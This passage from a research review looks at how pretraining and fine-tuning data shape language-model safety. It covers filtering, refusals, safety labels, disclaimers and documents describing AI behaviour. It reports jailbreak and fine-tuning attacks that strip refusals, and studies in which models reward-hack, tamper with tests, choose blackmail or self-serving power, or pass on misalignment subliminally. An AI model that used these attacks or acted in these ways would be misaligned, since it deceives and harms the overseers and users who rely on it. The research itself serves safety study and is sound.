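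Some of the removed text was probably criticism of harmful behavior. An ordinary web crawl contains histories of massacres, reports of fraud trials, advice for victims of harassment and forum replies telling an abusive poster to stop. A strict filter is likely to remove much of this along with the abuse, because both cover the same subjects. The model trained on raw text had therefore already seen some harmful content alongside criticism of it. Losing that criticism could explain the higher attack success rate just as well as losing the abuse could. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to remove only the abuse and keep the criticism.

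The later steps don't isolate exposure either. Training on refusals is direct practice at the behavior the test measures, so it would probably help even a model that had been trained on plenty of abuse. The refusals were also added on top of the rewritten text, and Maini and colleagues did not report a model trained on only the safest text and refusals. If that model did as well as the one with rewritten text, practice at refusing would matter more than knowledge of harm. None of the steps restores the original harmful wording, so the best models in the series learned about harmful subjects almost entirely from another model's words. These results are good evidence for explanation and practice, but very little evidence for raw exposure of the kind Li and colleagues tested.

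In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), some of the same researchers trained more models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. All but one were trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training, then on a mix that included the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The remaining model was trained on only safe text throughout. It was the least safe when tested before any post-training and with ordinary text generation. This agrees with the earlier result, but no model was trained on raw text, so the experiment shows only that adding explanations and refusals is better than leaving them out.

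The safest of these models read only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. This counts against the idea that models need as much contact with harmful text as possible, since the model that received explanations from the start had more. Probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that received the explanations earliest, but those models weren't the safest under ordinary generation. They were the safest with SafeBeam, which directly uses the model's ability to recognize harm. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general command of language before it can learn from lessons about safety, though they did not test this.

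### Testing the filtered model again

O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering protected their biology models well, so Maini and colleagues' result puzzled them. They attacked two of the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on raw text and one trained on filtered text. The attacks were similar to those they had used on their own models, but this time the aim was to make the models comply with harmful requests. They then tested the models on 250 requests not used in the attacks, and GPT-4o graded the answers for compliance, correctness and specificity.

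The fine-tuning attack consisted of five passes through 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model resisted it only slightly better than the unfiltered one. The other main attack put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers in the prompt before the real request, and the filtered model was much more vulnerable to it than the unfiltered one. Two other attacks, one using an optimized string of tokens and one altering the models' activations, did not work well against either model.

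The fine-tuning results differ from those of Maini and colleagues, who found the filtered model slightly worse than the raw one. This may be because the attacks were different. Training on math problems only weakens refusals, while training on harmful examples teaches the model to comply. In both cases, the gap between the filtered and raw models was small, which suggests that filtering out harmful text has little effect on how well refusals survive further training.

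The weakness to examples in the prompt was larger and needs an explanation. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a useful account of why such prompts work at all. A language model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. Its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

*p*(next token | text so far) = Σ<sub>f</sub> *p*(next token | text so far, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text so far),

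where *f* is the kind of text. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change the model's estimate of *f*. In an invented example, a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time if it is continuing a conversation with a cautious assistant, and 90% of the time if the assistant is a compliant one. If the prompt makes the compliant assistant 2% likely, the model complies 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3% of the time. If a string of examples raises that likelihood to 80%, it complies about 72% of the time.

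This doesn't explain why filtering would make the attack more effective. One possibility, which fits the case for exposure, is that a model with a firm concept of harm responds cautiously to a harmful request whatever came before it, while a filtered model has a weaker concept and relies more on the pattern in the prompt. Nobody has tested this. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that results for such small models hold for large ones.

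Circuit breaking worked on these models, but it requires examples of harmful answers. The developer therefore has to bring back some of the material that the filter removed, though much less of it, to train the model not to give such answers.

### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for propensities?

O'Brien et al. propose that both sets of results are right. Li et al. and Maini et al. had suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behavior to resist it. O'Brien et al. think this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, and that filtering can still protect against the misuse of precise knowledge.

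The hypothesis makes testable predictions about a model trained on a corpus with both weapons research and abuse filtered out. The model should do badly on weapons questions under nearly any prompt that doesn't contain the answers, but it should be about as easy as an unfiltered model to talk into writing abuse, or easier. An attacker should also need far more data to restore the knowledge than to restore the bad behavior, because a few examples are enough to show a model how to comply but too few to cover a whole science.

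The evidence so far mostly agrees. The same type of attack, a prompt that begins with examples, had opposite effects in O'Brien and colleagues' two experiments. The biology-filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one, while the model filtered for harmful text complied more. The amounts of training data also differ in the expected direction. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, 300 examples removed most refusals, whereas 24,453 papers only partly restored the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out.

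However, these comparisons involve different models. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no refusal training, while the others had 1.7 billion and had learned to refuse. The tests also differed: one measured correct exam answers and the other measured compliance. In addition, no one had filtered harmful text out of the code-writing models' training data. Only an experiment that applied both kinds of filter to the same corpus would rule out these differences as explanations.

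In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford offer a more specific reason for the difference. Their medical models could use unfamiliar vocabulary as a cue for refusal, but a model filtered for toxicity can't. This explanation predicts something slightly different from O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. Refusal would depend on whether the harmful text has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model might learn to refuse slurs it had never read and still miss a polite threat.

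### Cases that blur the line

Complying with many harmful requests takes both knowledge and willingness. Maini and colleagues' refusals cover malware, hacking and fraud as well as harassment and discrimination. Almost any model can write an insult, but writing working malware takes skill. A filter that removes text on all these topics could make a model more willing to attempt malware but less able to write it. The filtered model would then score as less safe on a test that counts every attempt, but might score as safer on one that runs the code. O'Brien and colleagues' grader checked correctness, which makes their retest more informative than a simple count of refusals.

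Recognizing abuse can also depend on precise knowledge. A number or a cartoon animal may be a hateful symbol on one forum and mean nothing elsewhere. A model learns this from a small set of documents, just as it learns a fact about a virus, and filtering out those documents removes the knowledge. But here the loss may do harm, because the model could repeat the symbol or miss it in a request. In this case, O'Brien and colleagues' distinction and the argument for exposure both lead to the conclusion that filtering removes knowledge the model needs to behave well.

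Cleaning the data also reduces some bad behavior. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a language model to find toxic passages in a training corpus and rewrite them with the same meaning. Training GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on the rewritten corpus cut its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. The method also outperformed competing methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters. This agrees with the first row of Li and colleagues' table, where the model trained without 4chan data was less toxic without any intervention. Both results concern what a model writes by default, which is a weaker test than whether it resists someone trying to make it misbehave. Shao and colleagues also started with models already pretrained on raw web text, so their result can't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on toxic text.

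Default behavior can be durable, though, which is the most serious problem for a simple division between knowledge and propensities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data described the behavior of AI systems differently. The resulting differences in the models' own behavior lasted through post-training. Researchers then trained the models further on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to test whether harmless training would bring back tendencies that post-training had only suppressed. The rate of misaligned behavior generally stayed the same, whatever the pretraining data.

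So pretraining data can have a lasting effect on a propensity, as Maini and colleagues' results for models with refusals and moral education also suggest. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is still consistent with this evidence if it is only about removing data. Removing bad examples takes away one source of a bad habit, but the model can still learn the habit from other sources or from a few examples in a prompt. Adding good examples teaches it a different habit. On this reading, the safest-text model did badly because nothing replaced what the filter removed. It is unclear whether the model also needed to see the original harmful text.

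### Would larger models need the exposure?

The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and later work has not repeated them at a larger size. The follow-up on timing also used 1.7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues went up to 7 billion but did not pretrain from scratch. Castillo and colleagues did pretrain a model, with 3 billion parameters and a separate channel that carries a description of the text to come. The prompt can't alter that channel, which is meant to prevent the shift in *f* that makes example prompts work. Their model was more resistant than comparable open models to prompts optimized to counteract the steering, and a smaller version beat a closely matched ordinary model. But they trained on educational web pages and did not vary the amount of harmful text.

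Exposure to harmful text may matter less as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text, and that the gap closed as the models got larger. If the same is true of abuse, a large filtered model could learn to recognize it from post-training examples. But medical text has its own vocabulary, so abuse might not follow the same pattern.

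Large models also train on so much text that no realistic filter could remove everything harmful. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% of them toxic, a filter that catches 95% of the toxic text would leave 5 billion tokens of it. That is nearly as much as the roughly 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan in the training data of Li and colleagues' most heavily exposed models, but it would be 0.05% of the corpus instead of more than a fifth. Whether a model trained on the filtered corpus would form a clear concept of toxicity depends on whether the total amount of toxic text matters or its share. Li and colleagues changed both together, so their results can't show which one matters.

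## Does harmful text marked as harmful protect a model or teach it the harm?

A developer who keeps harmful text and adds a warning wants the model to learn the warning. But in pretraining, a model learns to predict the whole document, including the part the warning is about. Suppose a document consists of a claim *c* followed by a refutation *r*. Training adjusts the weights to raise

log *p*(*c*, *r*) = log *p*(*c*) + log *p*(*r* | *c*).

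The first term would be the same without the refutation, so it trains the model to write the claim as much as raw exposure would. The refutation adds the second term, which teaches the model what usually follows the claim. The refutation therefore gives no protection if an attacker can get the model to write the claim and then stop.

The position of the warning matters, though. If a warning *w* comes before the claim, the first term becomes log *p*(*c* | *w*), and the model practices writing the claim only after a warning. In fine-tuning, a developer can put the claim in the user's message and train the model only on its reply, so the model doesn't directly practice writing the claim. Only experiments can show whether a model trained in these ways still becomes more likely to make the claim without a warning. People are sometimes swayed by a claim even when they read it in a refutation. In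 McGuire's Illinois experiment, students who read only a refutation ended up a little less sure of the truism than students who read nothing.

### A world of invented drugs

This question is hard to test on real web text, because people disagree about which passages are harmful and nobody can list everything a model was trained on. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore uses a small made-up world called MedSafetyWorld, which has 10,000 drugs with invented names such as "carvoraidon" and 1,500 health outcomes, some of which count as unsafe. Drugs lead to outcomes either alone or in pairs. The researchers used a large pool of templates to turn these links into sentences, then trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of the resulting text.

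A sentence can name the drug first or the outcome first, and the outcome can be safe or unsafe, which makes four kinds of statement.

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drug to outcome | "Drug A leads to lower blood pressure" (harmless) | "Drug B leads to heart failure" (harmless) |
| Outcome to drug | "Lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A" (harmless) | "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" (harmful) |

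Only the statement at the bottom right counts as harmful, because it answers someone looking for a way to cause heart failure. The statement above it gives the same fact, but as a warning.

Li and colleagues pretrained a baseline model on all four kinds of statement and four other models on altered versions of the data. Post-training then taught every model to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. They tested two attacks. In the first, they supplied the opening word of the model's answer, so that it had already begun to reply instead of refusing. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless examples. The table lists the attack success rates for the models trained on altered data.

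| Pretraining data | Opening word supplied | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every statement with an unsafe outcome removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety judgments inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The result for simple removal weakens the case for shielding. That model had never read a harmful statement in pretraining, but under attack it often named a drug that would cause the harm. It had read that drug B leads to heart failure and had seen many harmless outcomes traced back to drugs, so it could presumably infer the answer. A filter that removes harmful statements but leaves the facts they follow from does not make a model ignorant. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was closer to the third row, since it removed nearly everything on its subject.

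After such thorough removal, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, which Li and colleagues consider too large a loss. However, some of those questions are about dangerous side effects, which are the facts this filter removes. If they made up a third of the test, missing all of them would lower accuracy by about 24 points, more than the actual drop. The loss matters to a patient who asks about side effects, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at anything else.

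The result for rewriting is equally a problem for advocates of exposure. The rewritten statements described the unsafe outcome as dangerous behavior, yet the model trained on them was easier to attack than the one that never saw those statements in any form. If the rewriting left the name of the drug in place, this result fits the worry that a model can learn harm even from text that refutes it. The rewriting also used a fixed template, which is a much cruder refutation than a written explanation.

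Inserted safety judgments worked best, and general accuracy stayed at 75.0%. But this model became safer by practicing judgments on filtered data, without the harmful statements, so its success is not strictly evidence for refuted exposure. The judgments worked better when they were inserted during pretraining as well as post-training. The attack that supplied the opening word "Safe" succeeded 7.6% of the time with judgments in both stages, compared with 44.2% with judgments only in post-training. In a harder version of the world, where two drugs cause an outcome only through intermediate changes in the body, the rates were 16.8% and 64.2%.

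### Safety verdicts in real text

Li and colleagues then tried the method on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A small classifier supplied the verdicts. Each unsafe verdict came with the end-of-text marker, so the model also learned to stop there. The researchers could also add verdicts to the answers used in post-training, and they tested all four combinations: verdicts in pretraining only, in post-training only, in both, and in neither.

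The table shows how often a judging model rated each model's answers as unsafe compliance. One attack supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The other added an optimized string of tokens to requests from two standard collections, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Answer begun for the model | Optimized string, DirectHarm4 | Optimized string, AdvBench |
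|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the benefit came from post-training. Against the attack that began the model's answer for it, using verdicts only in post-training produced about 47 of the 57 points of improvement. Using them only in pretraining did nothing against two of the attacks and left the model more vulnerable to the third. The pretraining verdicts had helped before any post-training, when the labeled model completed 2.9% of a set of harmful prompts and the ordinary model completed 9.9%. Post-training without verdicts then evidently taught the labeled model to answer without judging its own output.

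When post-training also used the labels, adding them to pretraining cut the failure rate from 17.7% to 7.5%. With 330 requests in the test, that gap is about four standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. The model that had seen labels in both stages also recognized more unsafe answers, 91.2% compared with 80.4% for the model that had seen them only in post-training, though a slightly larger share of the answers it flagged were safe. The classifier that wrote the labels recognizes 91.3% on the same datasets, so the model had learned nearly all it could from those labels, and a better classifier might improve the results.

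More frequent verdicts seem to protect a model better. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, an attack that wrote the start of the model's answer succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words, 27% with one every 200 and 39% with one every 300. Li and colleagues give a related reason why the public model from *Safety Pretraining*, which Maini and colleagues trained with harmfulness tags at random points, performed worse. A random tag can come before the passage it is supposed to mark, so it isn't a judgment on anything the model has just read. The two models also differ in other ways, including the amount of pretraining text, so tag placement may not fully explain the gap.

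A model trained this way still has whatever harmful knowledge it picked up, so the protection lasts only as long as the model keeps judging its own answers. In one test, a user asked how to break into a car and the attack supplied the start of an answer. The model finished a confused sentence about tools, judged it unsafe and stopped. A company that hosts the model can mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and make every answer begin with a verdict. Li and colleagues found that these two precautions together cut the attack success rate from 20.75% to 0% after benign fine-tuning, and from 79.5% to 7% after adversarial fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights would take neither precaution, so the method offers almost no protection against deliberate retraining of published models.

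The web pages also came from a collection that its makers had already filtered for quality and safety. So, like the medical world, this experiment is good evidence for labeling mostly clean text, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer labeled a large amount of abuse.

### Does it help to call a false claim false?

False claims should be an easy case for refuted exposure, because a developer can just add that the text is untrue. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model adopts a false claim by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour, to egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

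The models acted on the claims as well as repeating them. One trained on the idea that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in practical tasks, and the models kept most of their false beliefs through four rounds of argument with another model. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, its belief in the claim fell only slightly.

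Disclaimers during training were not much better. In another version of the experiment, the documents carried disclaimers that their content was false, but the models still believed the plausible claims. The disclaimers weakened belief only in the egregious ones. This is probably because a model has already learned enough about gravity to support a disclaimer on a false claim about it. It has no such evidence about a golfer's private decision, so only a short disclaimer contradicts a long, detailed and consistent story.

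Source labels can affect what a model learns when the rest of the training data supports them. In an experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and other training text agreed with one outlet more often. The models learned to give that outlet's answers. A developer might therefore make disclaimers more effective by including independent text that supports them, though this experiment used simple descriptions of chatbots and did not test disclaimers.

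Even a model that can recognize a falsehood may go on using it. After training on the gravity claim, one of Slocum and colleagues' models applied the wrong law to physics problems, but identified that law as false when asked to criticize a text. Similarly, the code-writing models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones but complied with both.

#### Replacing the facts with false ones

If a model readily absorbs plausible falsehoods, a developer might try to make it safer by teaching it wrong biology in place of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on dual-use biology in two ways. The weak version contained errors too subtle for a layperson to notice. The strong version changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data of filtered models.

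The false papers often raised exam scores instead of lowering them. They made the models slightly slower to learn the real material in fine-tuning attacks, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but did not help against the other attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. This fits with the success of *Believe It or Not*, where every document about a claim drew on one detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. Writing a consistent false version of a whole science would take much more work than writing such a description for one claim.

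O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version aimed at propensities. They trained the small models from *Safety Pretraining* on answers that complied incompetently with harmful requests, hoping attackers would get useless help. This was largely ineffective too. None of these documents carried a label, so they don't count as refuted exposure, but the results suggest that text about a dangerous subject can make a model better at the subject even when its details are wrong.

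#### Correcting the text itself

Correcting a false passage before training means the model doesn't train on a false claim paired with a disclaimer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this approach with a real rumor. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

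The researchers trained a model on 100 passages containing the false posts, corrected versions of the posts or neutral text, with three training runs for each type. They then gave the model from each run 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model claimed that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false claims came in response to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson. The corrected posts led to far fewer false claims than the uncorrected ones, but the difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show whether the model still learned some of the rumor from them.

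The correction has to change the story as well as the details. When Tian and Rizoiu kept the misleading wording about arrests but changed the number to 24, the model's output still included the claim that police had arrested people for arson. The number 183 could also disappear from the output while the story remained.

A second experiment shows that a test can easily miss this kind of damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each of several false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used each model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions to choose one card from a board of eight cities by a fixed rule. The false training made this procedure choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. But with half as many false statements, one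 model switched from the true card to the false one on 18 boards, and on 12 of those it still preferred the true capital when tested directly. Later training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the card choices. A developer who checks refuted exposure only by asking about the refuted claim could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage.

#### Pairing claims with corrections in fine-tuning

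The clearest success for marked falsehoods comes from fine-tuning. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four small open models on about 30,000 truthful questions and answers mixed with 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false, each paired with a correction. The false claims and their corrections made up 5% of the mixture. On 200 false claims the models had not seen, their average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, with almost no loss in general knowledge.

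The protection spread beyond the subjects in the training data. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% about science and 62% about politics. Larger doses gave diminishing returns. When the dose for one model rose from 5% to 20%, its rejection rate rose from 79% to 85%, while its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 57.9% to 55.2%.

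These figures may overstate how much the models' judgment improved. Raza and colleagues measured rejection only on false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored well. Critics found the same problem in tests of prebunking games. The models also became more accurate on a test of common misconceptions, which makes indiscriminate rejection less likely but doesn't rule it out. Raza and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the truthful answers alone. But scores rose at higher doses, which suggests that the corrections did contribute.

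This worked better than disclaimers, probably because fine-tuning trained the model directly to reject or correct false claims. A disclaimer attached to a document doesn't show the model how to respond to the text.

### Descriptions of how AI behaves

A document can also describe a harmful behavior without giving an example of it. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether such descriptions alone could encourage the behavior, since web text contains a lot of discussion of how AI systems might go wrong. They studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score while defeating the task's purpose, such as by tampering with the test that grades a program.

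Hu, Wright and colleagues' preliminary 2025 report, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, compared two sets of synthetic documents. One portrayed Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other portrayed it as never doing so. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking, and both used the relevant technical terms about equally often. The researchers trained models further on these documents, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second.

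These changes depended on the claims about Claude in the documents, not just on the subject. After reading the reassuring documents, in which Claude never hacks, the largest model hacked less but reasoned more often about how to maximize its reward, which fits the worry about refuted exposure. The share of its answers with such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, and to 7.3% after it read the opposite. Some of the reassuring documents had included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

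Realistic post-training brought deceptive behavior and tampering with tests back to about the level of untreated models. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, some of them within the margin of error. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models in an environment that rewarded cheating. Those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude ended up seeking reward much more often than the others, even though intervening training had suppressed the difference. These effects are probably larger than those of scattered articles in an ordinary corpus, because the fine-tuning concentrated roughly 90 to 150 million tokens of such documents.

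#### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the same idea from the start of pretraining. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For the first, they filtered out discussion of AI and of malevolent nonhuman characters, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. The second and third trained on unfiltered data with added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the text. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the second model and well for the third. The fourth model trained on the ordinary corpus.

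The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and held out another set, drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
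|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removal helped, which supports shielding even where the harm is a propensity. Adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The comparison slightly favors adding, because each scenario from the articles had nearly 3,000 documents written to match it. The textbook scenarios are the better test, and adding still beats removing there by 16 points.

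Many of the good examples are a kind of refuted exposure, in which the AI in the story considers the harmful action and the document explains why it chose differently. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems facing such choices. *Alignment Pretraining* likens the result to fine-tuning methods in which an instruction permits bad behavior so that the behavior does not generalize. But nobody tested good examples that omit the harmful option, so it is unclear whether the model needed to read about that option or only about the right one.

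The advantage persisted after post-training on more than 2 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up safer than the ordinary model, although it had started out slightly worse. This resembles the 4chan experiment, where raw exposure made a model worse by default but easier to correct. Adding the text about AI lowered average ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

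These results are strong evidence that pretraining data can shape a model's stated choices, but it is less clear how well those choices predict its conduct. All the questions had two options, and the models were too weak for long tasks in which they could actually deceive someone or seize resources. The researchers could also afford only one training run per corpus, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that large developers use.

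### When should the lessons come?

If a model needs to see good examples or explanations, a developer has to decide when to introduce them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining kept their safety advantage after ordinary instruction training. After fine-tuning on math problems, the models whose training had introduced explanations and refusals about 20% of the way through pretraining gave the best results with ordinary text generation.

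With SafeBeam, the search method that relies on harmfulness tags, starting early worked best for direct requests, perhaps because the model had the longest time to learn what the tags mean. But SafeBeam was considerably more robust against optimized jailbreak strings in the models that started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary generation, timing made no noticeable difference to robustness against these jailbreaks.

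Models trained on the explanations and refusals from the beginning, or from 20% of the way through training, complied slightly more often with harmless requests than models that started later. Average scores on seven general tests ranged from 35.6% for a start at 60% to 37.2% for a start at the beginning, so starting early did not damage general ability. However, a model that starts later is also trained on fewer safety documents, because a start at 60% leaves half as much training time for them as a start at 20%. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

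Adding good examples late also worked in *Alignment Pretraining*. When they were added throughout pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. When about a tenth as many were added in a short extra phase at the end, it did so 15.2% of the time. This makes the method far more practical, since developers can apply it to an existing model without a new pretraining run. But documents about misbehaving AI also did more lasting damage when they came near the end. Together with the poor results for verdicts that post-training did not continue, this suggests that where a lesson falls relative to later training matters more than how early it begins.

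### Which kinds of marking helped?

The evidence is strongest for marks that give the model a response to practice. Refusals are the clearest example. In *Safety Pretraining*, refusals and articles of moral education accounted for large gains that survived fine-tuning on math. Other marks of this kind include corrections paired with false claims and verdicts at the end of unsafe answers. Counterexamples, in which an AI resists a temptation, produced the largest change in propensity, though only on questions with two options.

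Labels that only comment on a document did much worse. Disclaimers did not stop a 70-billion-parameter model from absorbing plausible falsehoods, and safety verdicts in pretraining gave no protection after ordinary post-training. Explanations fell in between. *Safety Pretraining* made models safer by rewriting harmful web pages with an explanation, but rewriting harmful statements in the medical world left the model easier to attack than deleting them did. The difference between propensity and knowledge could account for this. The web pages mostly concerned behavior that a model can learn to decline, while the harmful information in the medical world was a drug's name, which stays in the text even when the drug's effect is called dangerous.

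The medical world is also the only one of these experiments that compares removing harmful statements with rewriting the same statements, and its models had 135 million parameters. No comparable experiment has tested whether marking true, dangerous facts in a large model has any benefit over deleting them. Marking has also not been shown to withstand adversarial fine-tuning without a provider's precautions. The one marking method that Li and colleagues tested under those conditions failed about four times in five.

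## Does cleaning the fine-tuning data keep bad behavior out?

A fine-tuning set is small enough for another model to read every example, so filtering should be easier than in pretraining. Many of the examples are answers that an existing model (the teacher) wrote for a new model (the student) to imitate. If the teacher has a bad habit, a judging model can flag the answers that show it, and the developer can train the student on the rest.

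Filtering the data used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often fails to keep bad behavior out. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, describes such filtering as working "surprisingly poorly". This matters a lot for Google's Gemini models, because an earlier Google DeepMind update traced most of their safety-related traits to pretraining and SFT, not to reinforcement learning.

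### Three traits in Gemini

The researchers studied three traits. The first was negative emotion, which they measured by telling the model again and again that it was wrong and rating its replies from 0 to 10. The second was date confusion, in which Gemini summarizes a document from 2026 and doubts that the year really is 2026. The third was a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario. They listed seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

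1. Mild examples get past the filter, and the student develops a stronger form of the trait from them.
2. The trait passes through data that has nothing to do with it, an effect called subliminal learning.
3. Some examples identify the student as Gemini, which brings out whatever it learned about Gemini in pretraining.
4. The remaining answers still fit the kind of assistant that has the trait, so the student becomes that kind of assistant.
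5. The fine-tuning prompts don't cover the situation, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Certain prompts produce the trait no matter how good the answers are.
7. Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

To narrow these down, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the teacher. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student showed date confusion and blackmail. When the answers came from Olmo's training data, it showed neither. This difference counts against the last three explanations for these two traits. But negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, regardless of the teacher, so it probably depends on something in Google's prompts.

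The researchers then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Both traits showed the same pattern.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
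| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |

In the last two rows, the student never sees Gemini's answers to the selected prompts. The trait disappeared only when the student saw different answers to those prompts, so deleting Gemini's answers wasn't enough. Google DeepMind suggests that when a filter removes the answers to some prompts, the student generalizes to them from related behavior in the remaining answers. The experiments can't show whether the student picks up the trait from mild examples of it or from the general character of the answers. Either way, a developer who has a teacher without the trait should use it to rewrite the bad answers. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

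The blackmail results are harder to interpret than the date results. Almost every change to the data affected blackmail, and using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that involved refusals was enough to increase it. Olmo may also avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is one of the seven explanations. In an example reported by Scientific American, they fine-tuned a teacher model to show a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favorite animal. Filtering out references to owls would have removed nothing from the student's training data.

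Misalignment can spread the same way. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the researchers also had a misaligned teacher model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, then filtered that reasoning. Students trained on what remained gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and extra training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. One step of training the student to match the teacher changes the student's weights by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

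Δ · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the student's weights never move in the opposite direction from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. They usually move partly in the same direction, which can also transfer other traits. If the two models start from different weights, their *J*s differ and the argument fails. Anthropic describes a theorem with the same requirement and a demonstration in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher, though its training included no digit images and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

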